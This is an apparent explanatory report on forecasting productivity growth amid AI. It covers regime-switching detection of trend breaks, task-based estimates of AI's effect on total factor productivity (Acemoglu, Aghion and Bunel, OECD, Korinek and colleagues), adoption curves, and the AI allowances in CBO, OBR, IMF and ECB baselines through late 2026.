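The 2006 version is a better test because it uses the figures that were available each August from 1993 onwards. The probability of fast growth had risen clearly by August 1998, and by August 1999 it was almost as high as it is with hindsight. The paper dates the switch to 1997 and so describes this as detection within two years. Counting from 1995, as most economists now do, detection took three to four years. CBO raised its productivity forecast from 1.8% to 2.3% in January 2000, so the model would have put a forecaster perhaps six months to a year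 ahead of CBO. There is no similar test for the 1970s because the archive of past data releases starts in 1993.

The model also produced false signals. In the 2003 results, the probability of fast growth jumped during several recoveries after 1973 and then fell back. A version with only productivity and hours produced fewer false signals but was worse at detecting the real change. Kahn and Rich also tried adding share prices, which should respond quickly to better prospects, but found them too volatile to be useful.

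The model performed less well in the slowdown of the 2000s. From mid-2005, weak pay growth raised its estimate of the probability that the economy had returned to the slow regime. Statisticians then revised pay upwards, and by November 2006 the probability was below 5%. Kahn and Rich concluded that the earlier warning had been a "false alarm" and that trend growth was still almost 3%. Productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year from 2005 until the pandemic, so the warning was probably right, and the revision led the model to miss the slowdown as it was beginning.

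Pay is useful in Kahn and Rich's model because they assume that labour's share of income is stable. If AI raises output mainly by replacing workers, productivity could accelerate while pay lags behind, and the model would underestimate the change in trend.

### Repairing forecasts after a break

Because detection is slow, some econometricians have looked for forecasting methods that work reasonably well without it. Michael Clements and David Hendry developed the best-known account in books and papers from the 1990s onwards. They argue that the main cause of serious forecast failure is a shift in the average to which a model's forecasts return. Other faults, such as poorly estimated coefficients or missing variables, make forecasts less accurate but are less likely to push them in the same direction year after year.

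British productivity growth fell from 2.2% a year before the financial crisis to an average of 0.5% in the decade after it. A model that always forecast a return to the old rate would have overpredicted growth by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year over that decade. Re-estimating the model each year would have reduced the error only slowly, because the earlier decades would still have dominated the sample.

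Clements and Hendry's simplest repair is an intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If the model predicted 2.2% and growth was 0.5%, the forecaster lowers the next forecast by 1.7 points, from 2.2% to 0.5%. This is a mechanical version of the add factors that forecasters already use. Another repair is differencing, which rewrites the model in terms of changes so that the old average drops out. In the simplest case, the forecaster predicts that next year's growth will equal this year's. The two repairs give the same forecast if the model is just an average plus noise, but they can differ in larger models.

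The drawback is that the latest error also contains noise, which the forecaster then adds to the next forecast. Suppose the average has shifted by d and the noise has a standard deviation of s. The average squared forecast error is then:

without correction: d² + s²

with correction: 2s²

The correction helps only if the shift is larger than the noise. Shifts in US productivity growth have been about as large as its normal year-to-year variation, so correcting for a single year's error would have made little difference on average. If the forecaster instead uses the average error of the last four years, the corrected forecast's expected squared error falls to 1.25s², and the correction helps whenever the shift is more than half as large as the noise. But the forecast then takes four years to adjust fully to the shift.

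In *Smooth Robust Multi-Horizon Forecasts* (2022), Andrew Martinez, Jennifer Castle and Hendry tested this kind of smoothing on UK productivity and found that it could greatly reduce the persistent errors in existing forecasts. The method suits the British case because the shift was large and lasted for many years. It would do worse after a single bad year, since it would carry part of that year's weakness into the following forecasts.

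A forecaster who thinks a break has already happened can also discard the older data. Hansen says there is "no good theory" of how to forecast when breaks occur, and that experts give conflicting advice. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann show that the best sample usually includes some data from before the break, because a slightly outdated average can be better than a very imprecise one. With quarterly noise of 3 points, a three-year average has a standard error of nearly 0.9 points, too large to distinguish reliably between trends of 1.4% and 2.9%. In simulations, however, complicated rules for choosing the sample gained little over splitting it at the estimated break.

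All of these repairs work only after forecasts have gone wrong. They would have helped British forecasters in the 2010s, but no one could have used them in 2007 to predict that productivity growth was about to slow.

### Growth that no past regime resembles

Regime-switching models have a more basic limitation with transformative AI. A model estimated on past fast and slow periods divides all its probability between those two regimes, leaving none for a new one. If productivity growth rose to 10% a year, a model with regimes of 1.4% and 2.9% would, after a few quarters, put almost 100% probability on the fast regime and keep forecasting growth of 2.9% or less. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because a regime that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data.

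In the detection example, even a forecaster who starts by giving an 8-point rise in growth a one-in-a-thousand chance would be 90% confident of it after about three quarters. But the forecaster can't estimate the new regime's growth rate or the chance of entering it from past data, and has to set both by judgement.

A Kalman filter avoids this problem because its trend can drift to any value. But with the gain that Edge and colleagues used, it would adjust far too slowly. If growth jumped from 1.5% to 10% and stayed there, the estimated trend would be about 2.5% after one year and 5.4% after five. An intercept correction would catch up within a year, as would any forecaster who looked at the data, provided that official statistics measured the extra output properly.

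A very large break is hard to forecast but should be easy to detect afterwards. The smaller breaks that economies have experienced so far are hard both to forecast and to detect.

### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

Recent US figures have been strong enough to make forecasters ask whether a new fast-growth period has begun. *Productivity*, a Barclays research note (Millar and Giannoni, 2026), reports that nonfarm business productivity rose by 2.5% in 2025 and by 3.5% in the second half of the year. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) reports that it was 2.9% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that year-on-year growth had slowed to 2.1% in the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the past two years.

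Revisions have again changed the productivity estimates. Capital Economics, a research firm, noted in March 2026 that new payroll data had sharply reduced the count of jobs in 2025. Because fewer workers had produced the same output, productivity had grown faster in the first three quarters than first estimated.

Analysts disagree about how much AI contributes to productivity growth. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told clients that output in information and communication industries had risen in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. He concluded that AI was "making a large contribution to productivity growth", according to Fortune (2026). But falling employment in one sector is fairly weak evidence of AI's effect, since Brown attributed earlier job cuts there to overhiring during the pandemic.

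Bensaidani (2026), in the BNP Paribas report *United States*, argues that AI has spread too recently to have affected national figures and gives more credit to earlier investment and post-pandemic changes such as remote work. Millar and Giannoni attribute much of the strength in productivity to the business cycle and measurement problems. GSFM points to AI investment itself, which adds to GDP while requiring little labour. On that explanation, measured productivity can rise even if the companies buying AI haven't yet become more efficient.

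The most direct test so far is the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster. It applies a regime-switching model to data up to the end of 2025. The estimated probability that the economy is in a fast-growth regime is 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP) adjusted for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment.

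The gap between 57% and 21% probably reflects heavy investment since 2022, which has given workers more equipment and software. If companies expand their data centres more slowly and TFP growth does not pick up, labour productivity growth should slow again.

Abdelrahman and Foerster are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because the 1990s boom began in a similar way, with labour productivity pulling ahead of TFP from about mid-1996. When they ran the model on data ending in 1997, both probabilities were rising, and the one based on labour productivity was higher, but neither clearly indicated a boom. They used revised data, so the picture at the time was even less clear. The comparison shows that weak TFP figures don't rule out a boom, but it covers only one episode, and Kahn and Rich found several false alarms in the decades before that.

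Overall productivity growth of about 2.2% a year since mid-2022 doesn't settle the question either. That rate is close to 2.15%, the midpoint between the slow and fast trends in the detection example, so four years of growth at 2.2% would raise a forecaster's confidence in the fast trend only from 50% to about 53%.

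## Sizing a technology's effect before it shows in the data

Confirming a change in trend can take a decade of productivity figures, so forecasters who want to include AI now have to estimate its effect another way. Most start from individual tasks. They estimate how much of the economy's work AI can help with, how much of that work is worth doing with AI, and how much AI saves on each task, then multiply the three estimates. Others base their estimates on how much growth rose when earlier technologies spread.

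### From a single task to the whole economy

Suppose that reviewing contracts takes up 1% of GDP and that AI lets law firms do the same reviews with 20% fewer people, offices and computers. The resources saved are worth 0.2% of GDP. If they produce about as much in their next use as they cost, GDP rises by 0.2% with no extra labour or capital, so TFP rises by 0.2% too.

The economist Charles Hulten proved a general version of this in 1978. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, state Hulten's theorem as:

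change in log TFP = sum over all producers of (sales / GDP) × (change in log productivity)

The proof assumes that the economy is efficient, meaning that firms already use labour and capital where they are worth most. Output is then at the maximum that technology allows, where small reallocations barely change it. A forecaster therefore only needs to count the direct saving, valued at market prices, and doesn't need to know which industries supply each other or where the lawyers work next.

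To apply the theorem to AI, economists treat each task as a producer and group together the tasks that AI affects:

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks where AI pays × saving on labour costs × labour's share of costs

The last term is there because trials measure savings in workers' time, and wages are only part of what a task costs.

The theorem can fail if monopolies or other distortions keep resources out of their best uses. Even in an efficient economy it is only an approximation for large changes, unless each activity's share of spending stays fixed. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production. A large failure of the power supply would do much more damage than an equal fall in Walmart's productivity, but the theorem gives both the same effect because each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, the simple formula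 gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Allowing for oil's growing share of spending raises this to 0.61%.

For improvements, the formula errs in the opposite direction and overstates the gain. Suppose AI makes a fifth of the economy's work ten times as productive. With fixed spending shares, output rises by 58%. But tasks usually complement each other, and faster contract reviews are of limited use if the building work still takes as long. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, spending shifts towards the tasks that remain expensive. The AI tasks fall from 20% of spending to about 7%, and output rises by only 34%. Even if the AI tasks cost nothing, output would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to do the other four-fifths of the work.

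Economists call this drag from slow-improving sectors Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that it took a total of 20 percentage points off US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014. But the approximation works well for the modest gains that most forecasters consider. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in which the TFP gain is 3.2% with the approximation and 2.9% with the exact solution. Forecasters disagree far more about the inputs.

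### A tenfold gap from the same formula

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who released it in 2024. His paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), applies a version of Hulten's theorem to existing estimates of which tasks AI can affect and how much it saves on each. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel 2024) uses the same formula with different numbers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two. The last column of this table shows Acemoglu's result when a single input is changed to Aghion and Bunel's value.

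| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's gain with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | – |

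Spread evenly over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth and Aghion and Bunel's adds 0.68.

The difference in exposure figures accounts for nearly half the gap (measured in logarithms). The 20% comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether a language model could greatly reduce the time each task takes. Aghion and Bunel use about 60% for the United States, from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require. The 60% is probably too high for the formula, because a job that relies on abilities AI has can still include many tasks AI can't help with.

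The 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who found that at current costs US firms would profit from using AI in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies this share to all AI for the whole decade. This amounts to assuming that AI will not get cheaper, which is hard to defend. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year. In Svanberg's projections, that raises the share to about 50% after ten years, and a fall of 50% a year would raise it to about 80%.

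A forecaster who accepts both criticisms could keep Acemoglu's exposure figure and take the other inputs from Aghion and Bunel. The gain would then be about 2.3% over ten years, or 0.23 percentage points a year. Using the lowest and highest inputs they consider plausible, Aghion and Bunel estimate a gain of between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year.

### What the trials measured

Both estimates of labour savings draw on the same few trials. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a gain of 40% in professional writing. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support agents' productivity rose by 14% in the first month with an AI assistant. Acemoglu averages the two to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel instead use the gain of about 25% that the agents reached after a few months, and add a trial by Sida Peng and colleagues in which programmers gained 56%. Their average is 40%. Acemoglu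 left out the programming trial because it tested a single, very narrowly defined task.

These averages mix two kinds of measurement. The writing and programming trials measured how much less time people needed, while the customer-support study measured how many more problems they solved per hour. Needing 40% less time allows 67% more output per hour, but solving 15% more problems per hour saves only 13% of the time on each, so an average of the two measures is only a rough guide to costs.

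It is also unclear how much of a gain in a trial carries over to a whole company. Brault and colleagues describe a trial of Microsoft's Copilot in which workers spent less time on emails and documents and more on collaboration and preparation. The time saved adds to output only if the new activity is worth as much as the old. In another trial, consultants using AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better results. But on a task beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without AI. A company that uses AI for everything will also have some of these failures.

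Early adopters tend to be large companies with good data and technical staff, so their results probably overstate what an average firm would gain at first. Even for adopters, gains can be slow to appear. Kristina McElheran and colleagues studied tens of thousands of American manufacturers and found that those adopting AI became less productive before they improved. This pattern, which economists call a productivity J-curve, arises because companies spend time and money on training and new procedures before they see the benefits, and national accounts often record this spending as a cost rather than an investment.

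Usage data give much higher figures than trials. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory estimated from conversations with Anthropic's model Claude a gain of 1.6 in logarithms, or nearly five times as much output per hour. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic's usage data imply productivity growth of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year in the same task-based framework. However, people probably choose to bring Claude the tasks it does well. Korinek and colleagues, who include McCrory, use only about a quarter of the 1.6 as their starting value.

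### From a total gain to yearly growth

Dividing a ten-year gain by ten gives an average, but new technologies rarely spread at an even pace. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

adoption = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k × (year − midpoint)))

The ceiling is the share of users who eventually adopt, k determines how quickly adoption spreads, and the midpoint is the year when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Each year's contribution to growth is the total gain multiplied by that year's increase in adoption.

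Suppose a technology would raise TFP by 7% if everyone used it, adoption reaches half in year 10, and k is 0.4.

| Years | Adoption at end of period | Addition to TFP growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 12% | 0.14 |
| 6–10 | 50% | 0.53 |
| 11–15 | 88% | 0.53 |
| 16–20 | 98% | 0.14 |

Over the first ten years, the technology adds an average of 0.34 percentage points a year to growth, half of what a forecaster would get by dividing 7% by ten. The contribution peaks at about 0.7 points in year 10 and then falls. A forecaster who projected the growth rate of years 6 to 15 forward would mistake a one-time rise in level for a lasting rise in growth.

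Early adoption data don't show how widely a technology will eventually be adopted, because adoption grows at a nearly constant percentage rate while it is low, and a curve that will level off at 30% looks almost the same as one that will level off at 90%. Forecasters therefore borrow the shape of the curve from earlier technologies. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on such a curve. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it projects that AI will have made the economy 1.5% larger in 2035, almost 3% larger in 2055 and 3.7% larger in 2075. That is roughly 0.15 percentage points a year in the first decade but less than 0.04 in the last twenty years.

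OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, use three scenarios in which AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, at the pace of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones. Across these scenarios, between 30% and about 60% of US firms would be using AI in their core business by 2034.

### Estimates with newer inputs

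The trials and exposure ratings behind the 2024 estimates mostly date from 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then. More recent studies have updated some of the inputs. Filippucci and colleagues still use exposure ratings for 2023 models, but in two of their three scenarios they also count tasks those models could do with additional software. By these measures, AI can help with 50 to 80% of tasks in finance, software and other knowledge-intensive services, and with 10 to 30% in farming, mining and construction. Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI saves 30% on each task, the average of the three most precisely estimated effects.

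One set of estimates puts AI's contribution to annual labour productivity growth over ten years at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in the United States and Britain. For Italy and Japan the range is 0.2 to 0.8 points, partly because the industries that benefit most are a smaller part of those economies. The top of each range is for a scenario with more capable AI and rapid adoption.

These estimates are higher than Acemoglu's partly because Filippucci and colleagues apply the saving from faster work to all costs, not just wages. They argue that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer. Doing the same would nearly double Acemoglu's estimate, from 0.66% to 1.2%. The OECD figures are also for labour productivity, which rises by more than TFP when companies respond to new technology by investing more.

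Korinek and colleagues start from measurements of how people use AI now. They estimate that AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks, based on which tasks people use Claude for at work. To estimate how often people use AI for those tasks, they begin with a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of US firms reported using AI in late 2025. They lower this to 10% because these firms use AI for only some of their work. Multiplying the two shares implies that AI performs or assists with 1.4% of the economy's work.

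The percentage of the economy's work that will use AI is useful for comparing estimates because it combines exposure and adoption. Acemoglu's inputs imply 4.6% after ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 30%. Most US studies put it between 5 and 15%, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). Korinek and colleagues consider values from 4 to 30% for as early as 2030.

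Their inputs also give a rough estimate of AI's effect so far. With labour's share at 60% and a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 per task (in logarithms), AI had raised US TFP by mid-2026 by

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.25%

at the low end and 0.38% at the high end. That is already more than a third of the gain that Acemoglu expected over ten years, which suggests that the 2024 estimate was too low. The inputs are very uncertain, though. Claude is only one of several AI models, and the 10% is a judgement. And since Korinek and colleagues measure from 2024, the gain comes to only 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, far too little to identify in national productivity data.

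### Using earlier technologies as a guide

Forecasters who distrust the task-based inputs can instead estimate AI's effect from how much productivity growth rose during earlier technological revolutions. Aghion and Bunel also do this. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, when electricity was spreading through industry. In the United States, it grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, during the computer and internet boom. If AI has similar effects, it will raise annual labour productivity growth by between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points.

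The World Bank multiplies these figures by two thirds to compare them with TFP estimates, assuming that one third of income goes to capital. This gives about 0.9 percentage points a year for electricity and 0.5 for information technology. Growth then fell back in both cases, to 1.4% in Europe from 1933 to 1938 and to 1.0% in the United States from 2008 to 2017. Aghion and Bunel also expect AI's boost to production to be temporary.

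This method has the advantage of including everything that followed from the technology, such as redesigned factories and new products. But it also includes everything else that happened at the time. Paul David attributed only about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing to electric motors. If the same was true in Europe, the 0.9 points would fall to about 0.45. The sample is also biased, since economists choose electricity and computers for comparison because growth rose when those technologies spread.

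Growth-accounting studies cited by Filippucci and colleagues estimate that information technology contributed 1 to 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth during the 1990s boom. This is more than the 0.8-point acceleration because computers were already contributing before the boom. The acceleration is the better guide for adjusting a baseline that extrapolates past growth, because that baseline already includes the usual contribution from new technology.

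Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, adapt the growth accounting that economists used for computers, adding up the gains from producing a technology and from using it. They argue that AI will have a larger effect than earlier technologies because it improves software production, which is already a big industry. It makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies, a share that steam engines took around a century to reach. In their central estimates, AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

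Bontadini and colleagues also argue that AI's effect is already visible in US data, because software accounted for half of productivity growth from 2017 to 2024. That is weak evidence, since the figure covers all software and most of the period came before companies had access to capable language models.

### Gains that cheaper tasks leave out

The task-based formula measures savings on work that people already do. An economist applying it to factories in 1900 would have counted the savings from cheaper power but missed the larger gains from redesigning the buildings, which no trial in a steam-era factory could have measured. Most of today's AI trials give a tool to workers in existing jobs, so they can't measure the effects of ways companies may reorganise around AI.

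The formula also leaves out new products and services, which would add to the gain, and any new kinds of work that come with them. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that new tasks for workers appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones from 1947 to 1987, and about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. This history gives forecasters some reason to expect new work, but no multiplier they can confidently use.

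Faster research could matter more, because it might turn a level effect into a growth effect. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb, which raised growth only while it was spreading, with the dynamo, which led to further inventions, and the microscope, which made research itself more productive. Aghion and Bunel leave faster research out of their estimates because they consider its effect too hard to quantify. They note that AI can suggest millions of new materials, but researchers still have to test them.

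Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that it adds little by 2030. They assume research spending is a fixed share of GDP on any given date, so if AI makes GDP 5% larger, research spending also rises by 5%. That lifts annual TFP growth from 1.00% to at most 1.05%. Even in their most extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. They describe this as a likely lower bound because their model leaves out some of the ways better AI could speed up the development of still better AI.

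## What institutions' baselines assumed about AI by late 2026

Task-based estimates of AI's effect on annual productivity growth range from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point. In their 2026 baselines, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) allowed for about 0.1 points and the Bank of Canada for 0.2, while the IMF's July baseline added nothing. Spending on data centres and chips was already changing forecasts for the next year or two, in Korea by more than CBO expects AI to add to US output in a decade.

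### The baselines side by side

The table includes only the AI effects that forecasters put in their baselines, not the larger ones they describe as possible. Effects are in percentage points of annual growth.

| Institution | Date of forecast | Horizon | Growth late in the forecast (% a year) | AI allowance | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | February 2026 | 2036 | 1.8 (potential GDP, 2031–2036) | About 0.1, on nonfarm business TFP | Staff estimate for generative AI already in production |
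| Bank of Canada | 2026 | 2029 | 1.8 (potential GDP, 2029) | 0.2 | Staff calculation, assuming current AI capabilities |
| IMF | October 2026 | 2027 | 3.4 (world GDP, 2027) | None in the July baseline | Stated assumption |
| Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) | November 2025 | 2030 | 1.5 (GDP); 1.0 (trend productivity) | Most gains expected after the forecast period | OBR judgement |
| Federal Reserve officials | December 2025 | "Longer run" | 1.8 (median) | Not shown separately | Each official's judgement |
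| European Central Bank (ECB) | December 2025 | 2028 | 1.4 (euro area GDP, 2028) | Not shown separately | Staff projections |

The growth rates are not directly comparable. The IMF's 3.4% covers fast-growing poor countries and includes a rebound from the war in the Middle East, so it is not a trend rate.

Readers also can't infer much about a forecaster's AI assumptions from a growth forecast alone. Each Fed official submits one long-run growth rate without dividing it into labour, capital and total factor productivity (TFP). Two officials could submit 1.8% even if one expects no boost from AI and normal labour-force growth, while the other expects a sizeable boost and a labour force that hardly grows.

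CBO's forecast is closer to the second case. Between its 2025 and 2026 baselines, CBO halved its projection of US population growth to 0.3% a year, which leaves 2.4 million fewer working-age people in 2035. Its projection of output growth after 2026 stayed about the same. CBO described AI as an "offsetting factor", according to Bove (2026) in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*.

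### How CBO's 0.1 points become 1% of output

CBO made its first AI adjustment in the February 2026 baseline, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS. CBO applies the adjustment to total factor productivity (TFP) in the nonfarm business sector, about three quarters of the economy. An extra 0.1 points of annual TFP growth there directly adds about 0.075 points a year to GDP growth, which raises the level of GDP by about 0.75% after ten years.

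Companies also invest more when they become more productive. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) use CBO's sensitivity analysis to estimate that an extra 0.5 points of TFP growth would raise GDP by about 5% after a decade. At that rate, an extra 0.1 points would raise GDP by about 1%, which is how much CBO expects AI to raise output in 2036.

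CBO's estimate covers "generative AI applications currently in production", as quoted in Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*. CBO expects these applications to make companies more efficient only gradually, because companies typically take years to fit such technologies into their work. The Bank of Canada also assumes current capabilities, so neither allowance includes gains from more capable AI.

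CBO acknowledged that AI might speed up the development of new products and new tasks for workers, or might only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades. If AI only maintains that pace, the baseline needs no extra allowance for it.

The allowance makes little difference to the ten-year budget. CSIS, citing CBO's sensitivity analysis, says a lasting 0.1-percentage-point change in productivity growth changes total deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. CBO projects annual deficits rising from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036, so $300 billion is a little over 1% of the ten-year total.

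The choice matters more for CBO's debt projections, which run to 2056. Dynan and colleagues note that CBO has not publicly quantified its AI assumptions for the years after the first decade. Its projections imply average TFP growth of 1.1% a year over the thirty years, the same as the average from 2005 to 2024. In effect, CBO's long-run baseline assumes AI will help maintain the recent rate of technical progress but not raise it.

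### Britain's downgrade

The OBR lowered its productivity forecast as interest in AI was growing. Christensen and Thwaites pointed out in October 2025 that the OBR had not significantly changed its assumption about trend growth, by then about 1.25% a year, in eight years.

The OBR finally cut its forecast of trend productivity growth in November 2025. Moore reports in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* that the OBR expected a rate of 0.7% in 2026, rising gradually to 1.0% by 2030. Output per hour would grow by 4.3% over the five years, compared with 6.4% if productivity grew by 1.25% every year. The OBR also cut its forecast of GDP growth in 2026 from 1.9% to 1.4% and expected 1.5% in each later year. It estimated that lower productivity would reduce tax revenue by about £16 billion in 2029–30.

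The OBR has also estimated that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth within ten years. This is consistent with the downgrade because 0.8 points is the top of a very uncertain range, and the OBR expects most of the gains to come after its five-year forecast ends. If AI added the full amount to a trend of 1.0%, productivity would grow by 1.8% a year, well above the old forecast but below the 2.2% that Britain achieved in the decade before the financial crisis.

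For now, factors other than AI dominate the British forecast. *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (Hall-Strutt, 2026) summarises the October 2026 edition, in which higher energy prices reduce growth in 2027. The government still meets its main budget target, but the margin is small compared with the risks around the forecast.

The OBR may not be able to leave most of AI's effect out of its forecast for much longer. The forecast in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) already runs to 2031–32, and the end date moves forward a year every year. If the gains come mainly in the early 2030s, the OBR will soon have to decide how much tax revenue to forecast from them.

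### Larger figures outside the baselines

ECB policymakers have said in speeches that AI could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth if companies adopt it broadly. That would be a big change for the euro area, where the IMF expects GDP to grow by only 1.1% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027. Because the estimate depends on broad adoption, it can't simply be added to the ECB's growth forecast or assumed to be in it already.

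The condition is hard to meet. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the European Investment Bank studied more than 12,000 European companies and estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, with no sign of job losses in the short run. If companies producing a quarter of output adopted AI over ten years and each gained 4%, annual productivity growth would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. For a rise of 0.4 points, practically every company would have to adopt it. Better AI could raise the gain per company, in which case adoption would not need to spread as far.

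In March 2023, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by almost 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. That November, they added AI to their long-term growth forecasts, but with a much smaller effect. They expected it to start to have a measurable effect on US GDP growth in 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points a year by 2034.

The difference is mainly due to timing. The larger estimate applied to the ten years after companies had widely adopted the technology, while the baseline depended on when they would adopt it. A forecaster who put the 1.5 points into a baseline for the next ten years would be assuming that widespread adoption had already happened.

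In a January 2024 study, Oxford Economics and the IT services company Cognizant estimated that generative AI could raise US productivity by 1.7% to 3.5% over ten years, depending on adoption, or roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points a year if spread evenly. These were possible outcomes, and Oxford Economics, like the World Bank, also explores larger effects in scenarios outside its baseline.

The asset manager Vanguard expects more growth from AI than most institutions do. Its outlook for 2026 put the chance of US growth reaching 3% in the coming years at about 60%, largely because of AI. CBO and the Bank of Canada instead forecast slower growth and treat faster growth as an upside risk.

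### Data centres and chip exports

AI can raise GDP long before it makes anyone more productive, because GDP includes spending on data centres and the equipment inside them. Much of that equipment is imported. If an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips and servers, US investment rises by $100 million but US GDP rises by only $40 million. Most of the other $60 million counts as output in the countries that make the equipment.

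This boost to growth lasts only while investment keeps rising. If AI investment, after subtracting imports, rises from 1% of GDP to 1.5% in a year, it adds about half a percentage point to growth that year. If it stays at 1.5% the next year, it adds almost nothing to growth. If it instead falls back to 1%, it takes half a point off growth.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published in July, made two assumptions about AI. It assumed that the technology cycle would "moderate", which limits the boost from investment, and that there would be "no exogenous boost to productivity growth", meaning that IMF staff did not add one from outside their usual forecasts. This does not exclude every effect of AI on productivity, because AI may be responsible for some of the continued "productivity strength" that the IMF gave as one reason for its US forecast.

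The investment boom had already made the IMF's April forecasts look too low for some countries. In the first quarter of 2026, annualized growth in the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) was an average of 4.4 percentage points higher than forecast. In the rest of the world, it was 0.3 points lower than forecast. Korea grew at a 7.5% annual rate, compared with a forecast of 1.8%, even though it depends heavily on energy from the Middle East.

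In July, the IMF raised its forecast for Korean growth by 0.7 points to 2.6% for 2026 and by 0.4 points to 2.5% for 2027, which puts Korean output in 2027 about 1.1% above the April forecast. CBO expects AI to raise US output by 1% over ten years. The two figures measure different things, since Korea gains from selling AI hardware, while the US gain is expected to come from using it. But a forecaster who looked only at AI's effect on productivity would have missed the larger and more immediate effect of hardware sales.

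The IMF expected Korea to lose some of its early gain. The first-quarter surprise left Korean output about 1.4% higher than forecast. If the IMF had kept its April growth forecasts for the remaining quarters, its forecast for 2026 growth would have risen by about 1.4 points. It rose by only half that, so the IMF must have lowered its growth forecast for the rest of the year. This fits its assumptions of a slower technology cycle and higher energy prices.

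The IMF's October forecast still assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the IMF expected US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, with the 2027 figure slightly higher than in its July forecast. The number of countries accounting for 95% of world growth fell from 54 in April to 32 in October, partly because the gains from AI were concentrated. The United States and China accounted for more than three quarters of net import demand for AI-related equipment.

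Countries that supply AI hardware are therefore exposed to spending decisions by a few companies abroad. On the day the IMF published its October forecast, investors were selling AI-related shares across Asia, and Korea's main share index closed 5.5% lower. The IMF had warned in July that a correction in the AI cycle could reduce Korean growth.

CBO's February forecast has a similar pattern to the IMF's. Bove reports that CBO expected business investment to grow by 3.9% in 2026, largely because of data centres, advanced computers and the software and other intellectual property needed for AI. CBO then expects investment growth to slow until 2029 and pick up in 2030, but to stay above potential GDP growth throughout. Even without a boom, AI equipment can keep supporting growth by giving workers more capital.

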